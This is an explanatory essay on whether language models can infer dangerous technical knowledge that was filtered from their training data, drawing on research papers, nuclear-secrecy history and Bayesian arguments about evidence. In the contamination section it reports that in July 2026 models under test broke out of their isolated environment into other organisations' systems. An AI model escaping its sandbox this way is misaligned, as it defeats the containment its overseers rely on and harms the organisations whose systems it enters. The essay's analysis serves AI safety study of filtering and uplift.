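# Can a language model infer dangerous technical knowledge it was never taught?

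## What would count as inferring something never taught?

A large language model is a program that produces text. It draws most of its knowledge from its training text, or corpus, a collection of web pages, scientific papers, computer code and other documents that can run to trillions of words. Every corpus lacks some technical knowledge. Classified designs and unpublished measurements were presumably never online, and developers can delete pages that might help someone build a weapon. AI safety researchers want to know how much of this missing knowledge a model could work out from the text it was trained on.

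Whether a model can infer what it was never taught determines whether keeping dangerous material out of its training corpus protects anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists removing examples that contain dangerous knowledge, usually called data filtering, among the steps developers can take when preparing a corpus. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues warn in *Connecting the Dots* that filtering removes the explicit information but can leave hints in other documents, which a model might piece together. The same worry applies to unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. If this worry is justified, a developer could delete every dangerous page and still release a model that supplies the same information.

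### How a model learns from text

A model's weights start as billions of random numbers. Training software cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, feeds the model a stretch of text and has it predict the next token. After each prediction, the software adjusts the weights to make the correct token a little more likely. If thousands of passages give the boiling point of water, the model ends up with weights that produce the right number. The finished model holds the combined effect of the documents on its weights, not the documents themselves, although it can reproduce text that recurs often in the corpus word for word.

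*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team of the Institute of Foundation Models, gives a rare full account of such a corpus, and the team publishes its data and code. Four of the team's six models learned from the same 22 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and other material. Other language models wrote about 10 trillion of those tokens, partly because knowledge about a topic is spread across many documents. For each of about 6 million questions, the team's software retrieved the eight most relevant documents and had a model write new texts from them, including some that lay out reasoning from evidence to a conclusion. This complicates the phrase "never taught", because the corpus may contain model-written conclusions that no human ever wrote down.

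Later tuning changes the model's behaviour more than its factual knowledge. Developers train it further on example answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. The largest K2-Horizon model attempted tasks in settings such as a software sandbox, a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user. The scores also provide information, so thousands of scored attempts at proofs or programs could lead a model to a method that no document describes. This works where a checker can tell success from failure, as in mathematics and coding, but it doesn't help with a material that nobody has measured.

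### Memory, written reasoning and documents

*Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking a model who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model told to answer immediately may correctly name Camilo José Cela without writing anything else. Either it memorised the whole answer, or it internally combined Swift's birth year, 1989, with the name of that year's laureate. Evans calls the second possibility out-of-context reasoning, which means using information from training that is absent from the prompt to reach a conclusion that no training document contains. He acknowledges that researchers often cannot be sure which of the two has happened, and he picks examples that a model is unlikely to have memorised.

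If the same model is allowed to write before answering, it will put down the year and then the name. Developers call this intermediate writing a chain of thought. It helps because the model can use each written step in the next, which breaks a long problem into many short ones. A model with a search engine or a folder of documents can look up both facts instead.

These routes need different things from the training corpus. Recall needs the fact itself, while reasoning, written or internal, needs only the facts from which it can be inferred. Search needs neither to be in the corpus if the model can look up those underlying facts when someone asks, so a model with web access can fetch the same page that its developer deleted before training.

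*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) compared the training documents that influence factual recall with those that influence reasoning. The researchers gave two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, 40 factual questions and 40 small mathematical problems each, and estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had raised or lowered the probability of the model's answer. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. They almost never contained the answer to a mathematical problem, even when the researchers could find it elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents for these problems tended to show a procedure, such as code for calculating a slope, and a document that helped with one slope problem usually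 helped with others. The result does not transfer directly to engineering, because the problems were school mathematics and the sample was a small part of the training corpus. But it suggests that removing the documents that contain an answer harms a model's ability to recall it far more than its ability to calculate it.

### Five cases and an imaginary alloy

Suppose a foundry makes an alloy named halvite, and the foundry's data sheet, which is in the training corpus, gives the melting point as 640 °C. The melting point is then a *stated fact*, meaning that at least one training document gives it outright, so the model needs only memory to report it.

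A *scattered fact* is one that no single document contains but several together imply. For example, no document gives the density of halvite, but a museum catalogue lists a halvite bell that weighs 54 kilograms, and a shipping form for the same bell gives its volume of metal as 9 litres. Together they imply a density of 6 kilograms per litre. The foundry knows the density and may have tried to keep it off the web, but a filter that targets foundry documents won't remove the museum catalogue.

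An *unmade connection* is a link that nobody has yet drawn between two published findings. Suppose a metallurgist has found that halvite grows a chalky film as it cools, and a potter has found that such films keep wet clay from sticking to a mould, but nobody has proposed making moulds from halvite. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) recounts a famous real case. In 1986 Don Swanson linked the literature on fish oil, through its effects on blood viscosity, to the literature on Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of the circulation. No publication had directly connected fish oil with the syndrome. Unlike a scattered fact, which somebody already knows, an unmade connection is new to everyone. It is also only a hypothesis at first, since the clay may stick to the halvite after all.

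A *derivable result* can be worked out from known general principles with enough reasoning or computation. For example, a rod of length L, warmed by ΔT degrees, lengthens by ΔL = α × L × ΔT, where α is a constant of the material. If the data sheet gives α for halvite as 20 millionths per degree, a 2-metre rod warmed by 50 degrees lengthens by 0.00002 × 2 × 50 = 0.002 metres, or 2 millimetres. Anyone with the formula and the data sheet can work this out, even if no document mentions such a rod. The pitch of a halvite bell in a new shape can also be derived, from the shape, the density, the stiffness and the laws of vibration, but this takes much more computation.

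An *unmeasured fact* is one that only an experiment can settle, because no published text or principle does. An example is the number of times a halvite hinge can bend before it cracks, which depends on microscopic flaws from the casting and which nobody has published a test of. A model can guess the number from similar alloys, and an engineer might find the guess useful. But if those alloys last anywhere from ten thousand to a million bends, more reading will not narrow that range without a test of the hinge itself.

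Something one model had to infer can be stated outright in a later model's training data. Once a foundry publishes a hinge test, for example, the result is a stated fact for every model trained afterwards. Any claim that a model inferred something therefore needs to specify a date and a training corpus.

### Repeating and inventing

A fact on a page that anyone can open is different from a conclusion that nobody has yet drawn, even if everything needed to draw it is online. People often overlook this difference when they say that a model's surprising output was on the internet anyway. Halvite's melting point was. The density, the clay moulds and the longer rod were online only in a loose sense, because the information needed to work them out was there. To work out the density, someone has to realise that a museum catalogue is relevant, find the shipping form, and see that both describe the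 same bell.

The opposite reaction, that the model invented it, has been tested thoroughly in mathematics. Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe how OpenAI's GPT-5 found published solutions to 10 problems that the site did not mark as solved. Someone who saw only the answers could have mistaken them for new mathematics. Scientific American later reported that AI tools had helped get about 100 of the problems marked as solved, mostly through improved literature search. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a screening of 700 conjectures labeled "open". The screening settled 13 of them, five through seemingly new solutions and eight because someone had already published one.

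Some results do look new. In January 2026 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved Erdős problem 728. A forum participant with a record of finding forgotten proofs searched for an earlier one and found none, though *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) notes that one may exist, since nobody can prove that it does not. In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) present five new results in Banach space theory, a branch of analysis. The proofs came essentially from a model, and the two mathematicians then checked and edited them. They also point out that the answer to an apparently open question may already be implicit in known results, which would make it a scattered fact or a short derivation. Such work is easier to confirm in mathematics, where a proof settles the matter, than in engineering, where a claim about a hinge has to be tested on the hinge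 itself.

*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) makes a more general sceptical argument, that anything a model produces is a recombination or interpolation of patterns in its training data. Even if that is true, a model could still work out the density of halvite, because dividing 54 by 9 is a recombination. Masley (2025), in *AI can obviously create new knowledge*, makes the point with a deliberately silly example. He had a model estimate how many pieces of avocado toast would cost as much as renovating Washington's Union Station. Probably nobody had known the answer, which was roughly half a billion, but two web searches and a division would have produced it. Masley doubts that a model could arrive at a radically new concept, such as negative numbers, from text without any hint of it. He may well be right, but most technical secrets probably do not need such a concept. They consist of values,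 choices of material and combinations of steps that an engineer could express in existing vocabulary.

The discoveries a model makes beyond its training data still depend on that data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) found that, in materials science and genomics experiments, models made more discoveries when a larger share of the facts in their training data appeared only once.

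### Why "never taught" is hard to verify

A model's score does not by itself show how the model got its answers. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) illustrates this with two students who score 92% in the same exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by using the answer key. With a model, there is the further problem that examiners cannot inspect what it saw. Contamination is the presence of a test's answer in the training text, but the paper extends the term to every way a model can get information about the answer without using the ability being tested.

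A model may correctly answer the exam question "What is the density of halvite?" with less inference than it appears to have made. The question and its answer may have leaked into the corpus. The question may be secret, but the foundry report the examiner took it from may be online. The foundry may publish the density after the examiner writes the question but before training ends. Or the question may be new, but the corpus may be full of puzzles about the weight and volume of bells, so that the model was never taught the density but needed less reasoning to work it out. Finally, a model with tools may find the answer during the exam. In July 2026, models under test broke out of their isolated environment and into other organisations' systems. Keeping the exam private prevents only the leak of the question and its answer.

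Searching the training corpus helps when the developer has published it. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that matches a model's output word for word against its complete training data within seconds. This kind of search misses paraphrases. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues took two sets of programming problems and searched the open corpus of the model Olmo 3 for passages with the same content in different words. They searched all of its later tuning data and a 1% sample of the rest. They found such duplicates for every problem in the easier set and for 76% of those in the harder one, and no single standard cleaning method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. A developer who filters hazardous text by matching phrases is likely to miss paraphrases too.

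Nobody outside the company can search the training data of most leading models, so researchers rely on dates instead. *InquiTree* (2026), a test of AI systems on scientific research, counts a paper as unseen if it appeared after the model's stated cutoff. *ShadowMiner v1* (2026) points out that an earlier draft of the paper may have been in the corpus, or that the model may have absorbed the idea from other people's writing without the paper itself. Angulo and colleagues accept "unknown" as a valid entry when evaluators report on contamination, and for closed models it is often the only truthful one. Even when researchers can search the corpus, a failed search is weak evidence that a model was never taught a fact, though one matching document proves that it was. Experimenters can avoid the problem by inventing the fact, such as the density of a fictional alloy, so that no corpus contains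 it.

### Holding knowledge, adding to a search engine, acting on an answer

Even when a model has been shown to infer something, we can tell little about the danger until we know which of three claims the inference supports. The first is that the model *holds* the knowledge, meaning that it gives the right answer when someone asks. A model can hold halvite's melting point and be no more useful than the data sheet. The second is that the model *adds* something to a search engine. Uplift is the term for how much better people do with a model than with a stated alternative, usually the internet, and only trials with human participants measure it directly. The third is that a person could *act* on the answer, which depends on things outside any text. Casting a halvite bell takes a furnace, the right metals, and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pass on by doing and showing and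 seldom write down.

A model can provide knowledge that it does not itself hold. GPT-5, for example, found existing solutions to Erdős problems in old papers. A model can also provide information that nobody is able to use. In its discussion of biological and chemical weapons, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates providing information from enabling people to use it. It says that AI systems can provide relevant information, including expert-level laboratory instructions, and that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that new models would help novices. It finds the evidence on how far material barriers still hold novices back hard to assess.

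Data filtering directly affects only the knowledge stored in a model. A model with a search tool can still look up a filtered fact that remains on the public web. If a fact was secret from the start, there is no page to delete, and whether the model can infer it depends on whether the remaining documents imply it. Filtering is most useful for facts that a few obscure documents state outright, that the rest of the corpus does not imply, and that a user would struggle to look up. A developer could try to make filtering work for more facts by also deleting documents that hint at them, but much of this material is dual-use, meaning that it serves legitimate work as well as harm. For example, the developer would have to delete the museum catalogue and much of what bell founders read.

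## Have people worked out secret technology from open publications?

Long before language models existed, governments worried that people could work out secrets from public documents. After 1945 the United States kept the design of nuclear weapons secret, but most of the underlying physics was already in libraries. At least four times, people without access to the secret files tried to work out how the weapons functioned. These cases can show that this kind of inference is possible, but they are weak evidence of how often it succeeds, because all four come from one country and one technology, and failed attempts would have left little trace.

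### The Philadelphia seminar

In the autumn of 1945, five faculty members and four graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania held a series of seminars on the atomic bomb. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) reconstructs the episode from government archives. The nine scientists had spent the war working on radar, not on the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, and none was an expert on the subject they presented. They read papers on nuclear fission published before the war and the Smyth report, an official history that the government released three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, with many technical matters left out. Where the report was vague, they tried to work out more by reasoning.

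They then turned their notes into a book manuscript. They claimed in the introduction that any physicist could have learned everything in the book by reworking the Smyth report and the recent literature. Reviewers at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the bomb, found that one chapter clearly broke their publication rules. It described, in simplified form, an idea that the Smyth report had omitted and that the government kept classified until 1951. The group had recovered this secret only as a general idea, in far less detail than engineering drawings would give.

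William Hutchinson, who ran the project's Declassification Office, accused the group of having seen secret reports. He asked how else they could have known the rate of plutonium production, or a word that officials considered taboo. The group's leader, William Stephens, replied that the New York Times had printed the rate and that the word was in Webster's dictionary. William Parsons, a senior Los Alamos weapons engineer, thought the physicists could have tried out their guesses on former Los Alamos staff and worked out from the conversation which ones were right. He called this "a most effective and unfair form of spying". Wellerstein reports no proof that it happened, but it would be contamination through conversation, which a search of everything the group had read would not detect.

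Censors can give the same kind of hint. Before one book with a section on bomb design was published, Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, warned that the War Department could hardly ask the authors for precise deletions without giving something away. He wanted it to make no comment, but Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, insisted that the section be removed. The authors agreed, and the book came out without it in late 1948. A language model that discusses a subject freely but refuses at one exact point could give its users a similar hint.

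### The Nth Country Experiment

The closest thing to a controlled test was the Nth Country Experiment at what is now Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Analysts used "Nth country" to mean whichever country might acquire nuclear weapons next. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which obtains and publishes declassified documents, the laboratory chose two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, in spring 1964 to produce a credible weapon design from unclassified sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They could use unclassified computing support, and their final draft took about three person-years of work.

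The laboratory tried to avoid giving the physicists hints by having them communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression would reveal that they were on the right track. Their report still has a section on possible security leaks that they came across, both at the laboratory and in the open literature. Government censors have removed the details and the bibliography, so outsiders cannot check how much the published sources revealed.

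Accounts of the result conflict. The State Department called the design workable in an announcement. Decades later, Dobson recalled that James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the report, had told the physicists that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Dobson and Selden judged their success partly by how stunned civilian officials were at their briefings, which is weak evidence that the design would have worked.

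In a critique included in the report, two other specialists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, wrote that the laboratory's detailed calculations did not match two of the team's numbers, and that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. The censors cut most of the rest. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, concludes that there is no evidence the design was a success, though nobody can be sure it failed either. He guesses that it would have yielded a few kilotons at most.

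The experiment supports the claim that three talented physicists got far enough in three years for at least one experienced designer to take their work seriously. That is narrower than the claim commentators often cite it for, that anyone can design a nuclear weapon. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, and put these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The team thought its design was credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without explosive testing. In the terms used earlier, a hydrogen bomb designer needed some unmeasured facts.

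### A student and a journalist

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, wrote a paper describing an atomic bomb to show that the government needed stronger safeguards on plutonium. Lange, in *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, says that Phillips found nearly everything important in public sources and made a shrewd guess about one component. But according to Princeton Alumni Weekly, Phillips said he had solved the hardest practical problem by telephoning the head of a division at the chemical company DuPont and asking. If so, an important part of the design came from someone with industrial experience, which makes the case weaker evidence about what a person can infer from reading.

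The physicist Freeman Dyson received the paper enthusiastically, and Phillips got an A. People on campus argued for months over whether the bomb would work. Nobody built it, and Wellerstein notes that Phillips's design drew the same criticism as the Livermore one, which was that a designer working from first principles has little reason to be confident that a weapon will behave as predicted.

The fourth case is an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, which Howard Morland wrote for *The Progressive*, a political magazine. Kirkus Reviews describes Morland as a former Air Force pilot with openly antinuclear views. He said that all his information came from unclassified sources. These included people as well as publications. Zhang and Henderson report in *AI “Born Secret”?* that he interviewed scientists and employees of the Department of Energy. In March 1979 the government asked a federal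 court to stop the magazine from publishing the article.

Of the four attempts, Morland's has the best evidence that the author got the main ideas right. In an affidavit for the government, the physicist Hans Bethe stated that the manuscript described the essential design and operation of thermonuclear weapons, and that these concepts did not appear in the public literature. Bethe was giving evidence for one side, but the government had little reason to seek an injunction against an article it thought was wrong.

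In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), the opinion granting the injunction, Judge Robert Warren considered what a person adds by putting public information together. Morland needed enough expertise to tell relevant information from irrelevant, and he had to ask the right questions or make the right guesses. Warren compared this with the work of G. I. Taylor, a British physicist who calculated the energy of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Taylor's answer was a derivable result, because he could work it out from the photograph using the laws of physics. Morland's was closer to a scattered fact, because the weapon's designers already knew it and he had to assemble it from hints.

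Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide, because building one also takes a large industrial base and a group of resourceful scientists.

The injunction did not last long. According to the Free Speech Center, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator and identified published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Another newspaper then published a letter in which a private citizen, Charles Hansen, also disclosed the secret. The government gave up, an appeals court lifted the injunction, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979. The letters support Morland's claim that the information was available, since other people could point to it too.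 But they were written after a well-publicised lawsuit, from which anyone could tell that there was something to find.

### When public facts become secret

American officials usually have to take a deliberate step to classify information, but nuclear weapons information is an exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called restricted data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons unless the government had declassified it, and the 1954 version of the law kept the category. Officials have read "all data" to include whatever a private citizen works out at home, and lawyers call such information *born secret*. This is why the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment needed security clearances to handle their own ideas. It also explains how Phillips could, as Time reported, produce a secret document entirely from public sources.

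A related practice, classification by compilation, also applies outside nuclear weapons. Under President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526, officials can classify a collection of unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that the individual items don't, and if that relationship meets the usual standards for classification. For example, if the density of halvite were a matter of national security, an official could leave the museum catalogue and the shipping form unclassified but classify a note that put them side by side.

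The government's case against *The Progressive* relied on the same reasoning. Its lawyers accepted that some of the information was public, and argued that the danger lay in concepts that nobody had disclosed together before. Warren agreed that this could justify an injunction, but he also found that the article contained vital concepts that were not public, so his ruling doesn't settle whether a compilation of purely public facts would be enough. *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* (Federation of American Scientists, 2015) describes a later case in which the Department of Energy asked the physicist Kenneth Ford for extensive changes to his book but did not try to compel them.

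Zhang and Henderson apply the born secret doctrine to AI. They think a model that explained how to build a nuclear weapon could well be communicating restricted data, even if it had assembled the explanation from public sources. If a developer releases a model's weights and anyone can retrieve such information from them, the weights themselves might be born secret as soon as training encodes the information. If the developer keeps the weights private and can block the dangerous answers, perhaps only the answers would be secret. The government could subpoena the developer for information or ask a court to prevent a release.

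The law penalises people who have reason to believe that the data will be used to injure the United States. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a developer's own warnings about what advanced models might do could count against it on this point. They are predicting what courts would do, and they rely heavily on the non-binding *Progressive* opinion. Developers also face a version of Bradbury's problem. A company without access to the secret files can't tell whether its model has produced a real secret or a plausible mistake, and an official who marked the correct parts would reveal them.

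Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and a process for evaluating models before release. But they wonder whether restricting information is the right tool if ordinary people will have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets. Phillips reached a similar conclusion in 1976, when he argued for better protection of plutonium.

### Knowing that it can be done

The Livermore team compared its position with that of the wartime Los Alamos scientists. Los Alamos had more people, more experience and some of the world's best physicists. But the Livermore team, unlike the Los Alamos physicists, knew that a bomb was possible. It also had two decades of additional technical literature.

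A simple calculation shows how much it helps to know that something can be done. Suppose a foundry wants to make a halvite bell that never tarnishes, and it has thought of 20 methods. It believes there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them works and a 50% chance that none does. The methods are equally likely to work, so each has a 2.5% chance. If a rival starts selling untarnished bells, and the foundry is sure that the rival used one of the 20 methods, the chance for each method doubles to 5%, but the foundry still has no idea which to try first.

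The news matters more after some methods have failed. Suppose the first ten fail. Without the rival's bell, the foundry would put the chance that one of the other ten works at 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.50), or one in three, and might reasonably give up. With the rival's bell on the market, the foundry knows that one of the remaining ten must work. The effect is larger if the foundry starts out more sceptical. If it had originally put the chance of success at 1%, the news would make each method a hundred times more likely to work.

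Knowing that something works also helps people find their own mistakes. Warren's opinion describes how French physicists in the late 1930s left an important effect out of an equation for the nuclear chain reaction, and no physicist noticed for about a year. Anyone who already knew the reaction was possible would have had a reason to look for an error.

The people in the four cases usually knew more than that someone had succeeded. By 1964, for example, the two general approaches the United States had used in 1945 were public knowledge, and the Livermore team chose between them. This is like the foundry learning that its rival had used method 7 or method 12. It can then ignore the other 18 methods, which saves far more work than learning only that one of the 20 succeeds.

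A language model trained on recent text has the same advantage for any technology that is publicly known to exist, because its training data shows that the technology can be built. Developers could remove every technical document about a weapon, but to hide the fact that somebody had built it, they would also have to remove or change many historical texts. There is no such fact to learn about a weapon that nobody has built, so the four cases are better evidence about whether a model could reconstruct an existing secret than about whether it could invent something new.

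### Knowledge that is not in the documents

All four attempts produced only documents. The Livermore report assumed that the imaginary country had explosives plants, workshops and a reactor, and estimated that producing the material would require several hundred staff and a facility costing about $60 million. The experiment did not test whether anyone could make these things work. Many scholars argue that open publications help least with this step, because much of the necessary skill is tacit.

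Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, developed the idea of tacit knowledge. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. Cyclists stay upright by steering into each fall. A physicist can write an equation for the correct curve, but most cyclists have never seen it, and studying it would not stop a beginner from falling off.

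The sociologist Harry Collins found a similar problem among professional scientists. In *The TEA Set* (1974) he studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. They had published descriptions, but none of them got a laser working from written sources alone. The successful ones had been in contact with someone who had already built one, and help from a go-between who hadn't built one was not enough. The length of certain electrical leads mattered, for example, but people who copied a working laser closely could get it right without realising it was important, so they had no reason to mention it to anyone else.

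In 1995 Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied this idea to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argued from the history of weapons programmes and the recollections of designers that tacit knowledge is crucial to the work. If design stopped and the existing designers trained no successors, some of that knowledge would disappear. Nuclear weapons would then be partly "uninvented", because a country starting again would have to reinvent some things that it could no longer copy. They did not claim that the world would forget the physics or that nobody could ever build a bomb again.

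The Nth Country Experiment seems to contradict them, because its physicists produced a design without having trained under a weapons designer. But the physicists' critics questioned how much confidence the design deserved, and such confidence comes from experience. Wellerstein points out that American and Soviet designers had calibrated their equations with thousands of test explosions. Frank agreed that written information had limits. In his briefing on the experiment, he recalled the popular belief that the secret of the bomb could pass to another country on a few pieces of paper, but he thought most technical people would expect the transfer of understanding to be much harder.

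Biological weapons programmes provide more evidence that documents are not enough. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley examined several programmes, including those of the Soviet Union, Iraq and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, to explain why programmes with money and trained scientists often achieved much less than expected. She argues that organisation mattered as well as skill. Secrecy kept teams apart, managers made poor decisions, and specialists had too little chance to learn from one another. Aum Shinrikyo's attempted biological attacks failed, even though it had scientists who could read the literature.

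These failures are strong evidence against the idea that anyone with a library can build a weapon. They are weaker evidence about how much tacit knowledge matters by itself, since a programme with bad managers and isolated teams may fail for several reasons at once. Aum Shinrikyo also killed people with a chemical agent in 1995, so a lack of know-how did not stop the group in every field. None of these groups could ask thousands of questions of a language model trained on most of the relevant literature.

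### Could a model recover know-how from text?

Some people who worry about AI and weapons reply that much of what we call tacit knowledge is written down, but scattered across many sources. Suppose one paper on halvite says to pour the metal "slowly", another describes a successful pour that took 40 seconds, and a third attributes a cracked casting to a pour that took 10. None of them explains what "slowly" means, but a reader who compares all three can tell that 10 seconds is probably too fast and 40 is acceptable. A human engineer who has the first paper might never find the other two, but a model could have been trained on all three, along with lab manuals, forum posts and complaints about cracked castings.

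The argument is plausible where authors have written down different parts of their experience, but much weaker where nobody knew that a detail mattered. If no paper gives the length of the leads on a laser, a model can't find the right length by comparing papers. It might notice short leads in a set of diagrams, or work out from circuit theory that long ones would cause trouble, but it would then be relying on an accidental record or a derivation. Other skills, such as recognising by touch that a mould is ready, may have left no useful trace in text.

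The evidence for this reply is mostly indirect so far. Morland's article shows that a person can assemble a technical secret from partial hints, though he could also ask people questions. Collins's laser builders were capable scientists who could still fail when working from published descriptions, but they had only a small literature on a new device. Neither case shows what a reader of millions of papers could recover. Researchers have started to measure this more directly with tests of unpublished practical know-how and with laboratory trials in which novices work with a model's help.

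## How much could a perfect reasoner infer from text?

A better reader might have worked out the right electrical leads for Collins's lasers from circuit theory. Some people who worry about AI think a very intelligent system could infer so much from text that gaps in the literature would hardly hold it back. Their critics think even a perfect reader would soon run out of useful evidence. Both sides usually have an ideal or superhuman reasoner in mind, so the argument is about what any reasoner could infer from text, not what existing models do infer.

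### The falling apple

The best-known version of the strong claim is in *That Alien Message* (2008), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Most of the essay is a short story set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to brighten and dim, one every second, and people record each change as a binary digit. After a month and a half they have about 4.2 million digits, or half a megabyte, roughly the size of a small photograph. They realise that the digits form a grid, and after years of analysis one of their two leading theories is that it shows objects in five-dimensional space. A new grid arrives every ten years. Much later they read a handful of the aliens' physics papers, learn more from the experiments than the aliens did, and use this to build machines in the aliens' world. The aliens think so slowly that, for them,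 all this takes three days from their first attempts to talk.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information his senses gave him. He claims that a "Bayesian superintelligence", meaning one that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, could be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame of a webcam video of a falling apple. He accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can infer from a given amount of data, but objects that people assume this limit must be close to what humans can do.

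The scientists in the story also needed new observations, though. After ten years with the first grid, they still had two rival theories. The first 128 digits of the second grid were compatible with one and looked nothing like what the other predicted. The third grid then forced a major change to their equations. A story isn't evidence for either side, but it is telling that even a planet full of geniuses couldn't settle on a theory in ten years without more data.

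### Counting the evidence

The rule that a Bayesian reasoner follows is short:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how likely a hypothesis is compared with the alternative before the reasoner sees a piece of evidence, and the posterior odds are the same comparison afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

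Suppose a reader thinks halvite is equally likely to contain tin or not, and then finds an invoice showing that the foundry bought tin. The chance of finding such an invoice is 80% if halvite contains tin and 10% if it doesn't, since the foundry might want tin for something else. The likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 10 = 8, so the odds that halvite contains tin go from 1:1 to 8:1, a probability of about 89%.

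We can also measure evidence in bits by taking the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 2 is one bit, and a ratio of 8 is three. Bits are convenient because the ratios of independent clues multiply, so their bits add.

Suppose that the whole recipe for halvite consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, such as tin or no tin and fast or slow cooling, and that every combination is equally likely. There are then 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible recipes. A reliable answer about one choice halves the number that remain, so identifying the right recipe takes 20 bits. Less reliable clues leave some doubt. Seven independent clues that each favour the same complete recipe by 8 to 1 supply 21 bits, which raises its odds from about one in a million to about two to one. Ten such clues supply 30 bits and raise the odds to about a thousand to one.

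Yudkowsky states the limit in the same terms, writing that a reasoner can't expect one additional bit of data to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect a catastrophe from AI, repeats this and adds that the resulting upper bounds seem very high. The bound is indeed very high for the K2-Horizon corpus, which contains 22 trillion tokens. Even at one bit per token, it would hold about a trillion times as much information as the recipe requires. But most of that information is about unrelated subjects such as football and tax law, so we can infer very little from the total about how many bits concern halvite.

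Text may contain no evidence about a technical detail. Suppose foundry workers let molten metal rest for either one minute or two before they pour it, and the choice doesn't affect anything that anyone writes down. Every document is then equally probable under both hypotheses, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the odds start at 1:1, they are still 1:1 after a billion documents. A perfect reasoner would give each hypothesis a probability of 50%, and more intelligence could not improve on that. Yudkowsky accepts that a bit cannot convey information about a quantity with which it has exactly zero correlation.

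Exactly zero is rare, however, and this is the best argument for the strong claim. A longer rest might slightly delay deliveries, for example. Suppose that the afternoon delivery box is ticked on 51% of shipping forms if the founders wait two minutes, and on 49% if they wait one. On average, each form supplies

0.51 × log₂(0.51 ÷ 0.49) + 0.49 × log₂(0.49 ÷ 0.51) ≈ 0.00115 bits

towards the truth. About 870 forms supply one bit, and about 8,700 supply ten, enough for odds of a thousand to one. No human clerk would notice the pattern, but a perfect reader would.

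But weak clues quickly become useless. If the difference were ten times smaller, 50.1% against 49.9%, the reader would need a hundred times as many forms, or about 87,000 for the first bit. The foundry may have sent only 300 bells, too few to produce that many forms, and photocopies wouldn't help because they add no information. The reader would also have to know from somewhere that a longer rest makes afternoon deliveries more common rather than less.

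### Considering a theory and having evidence for it

Yudkowsky compares people with an ideal called Solomonoff induction, a mathematical procedure that starts with every hypothesis a computer program can express, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates those weights as data comes in. It would take infinite computing power, and he calls it only a formalism. He would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will come close to using its data this efficiently.

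A reasoner of this kind has general relativity among its hypotheses before it has seen anything, so the claim about the apple is easy to satisfy. It is harder to see why three frames would lead it to take the theory seriously. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal argues that the passage is wrong or at least misleading. He takes it to mean that the superintelligence has no information except the three frames.

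A rough calculation supports him. At 30 frames a second, the third frame comes 1/15 of a second after the first. An apple released at the first frame has fallen ½ × 9.8 × (1/15)² ≈ 0.022 metres, or 2.2 centimetres, by the third. Near the ground, relativity changes Newton's prediction by less than one part in a billion. Over 2.2 centimetres, that is a fraction of the width of an atom, which a webcam can't record. The likelihood ratio between Newton's theory and Einstein's, given these frames, is therefore practically 1.

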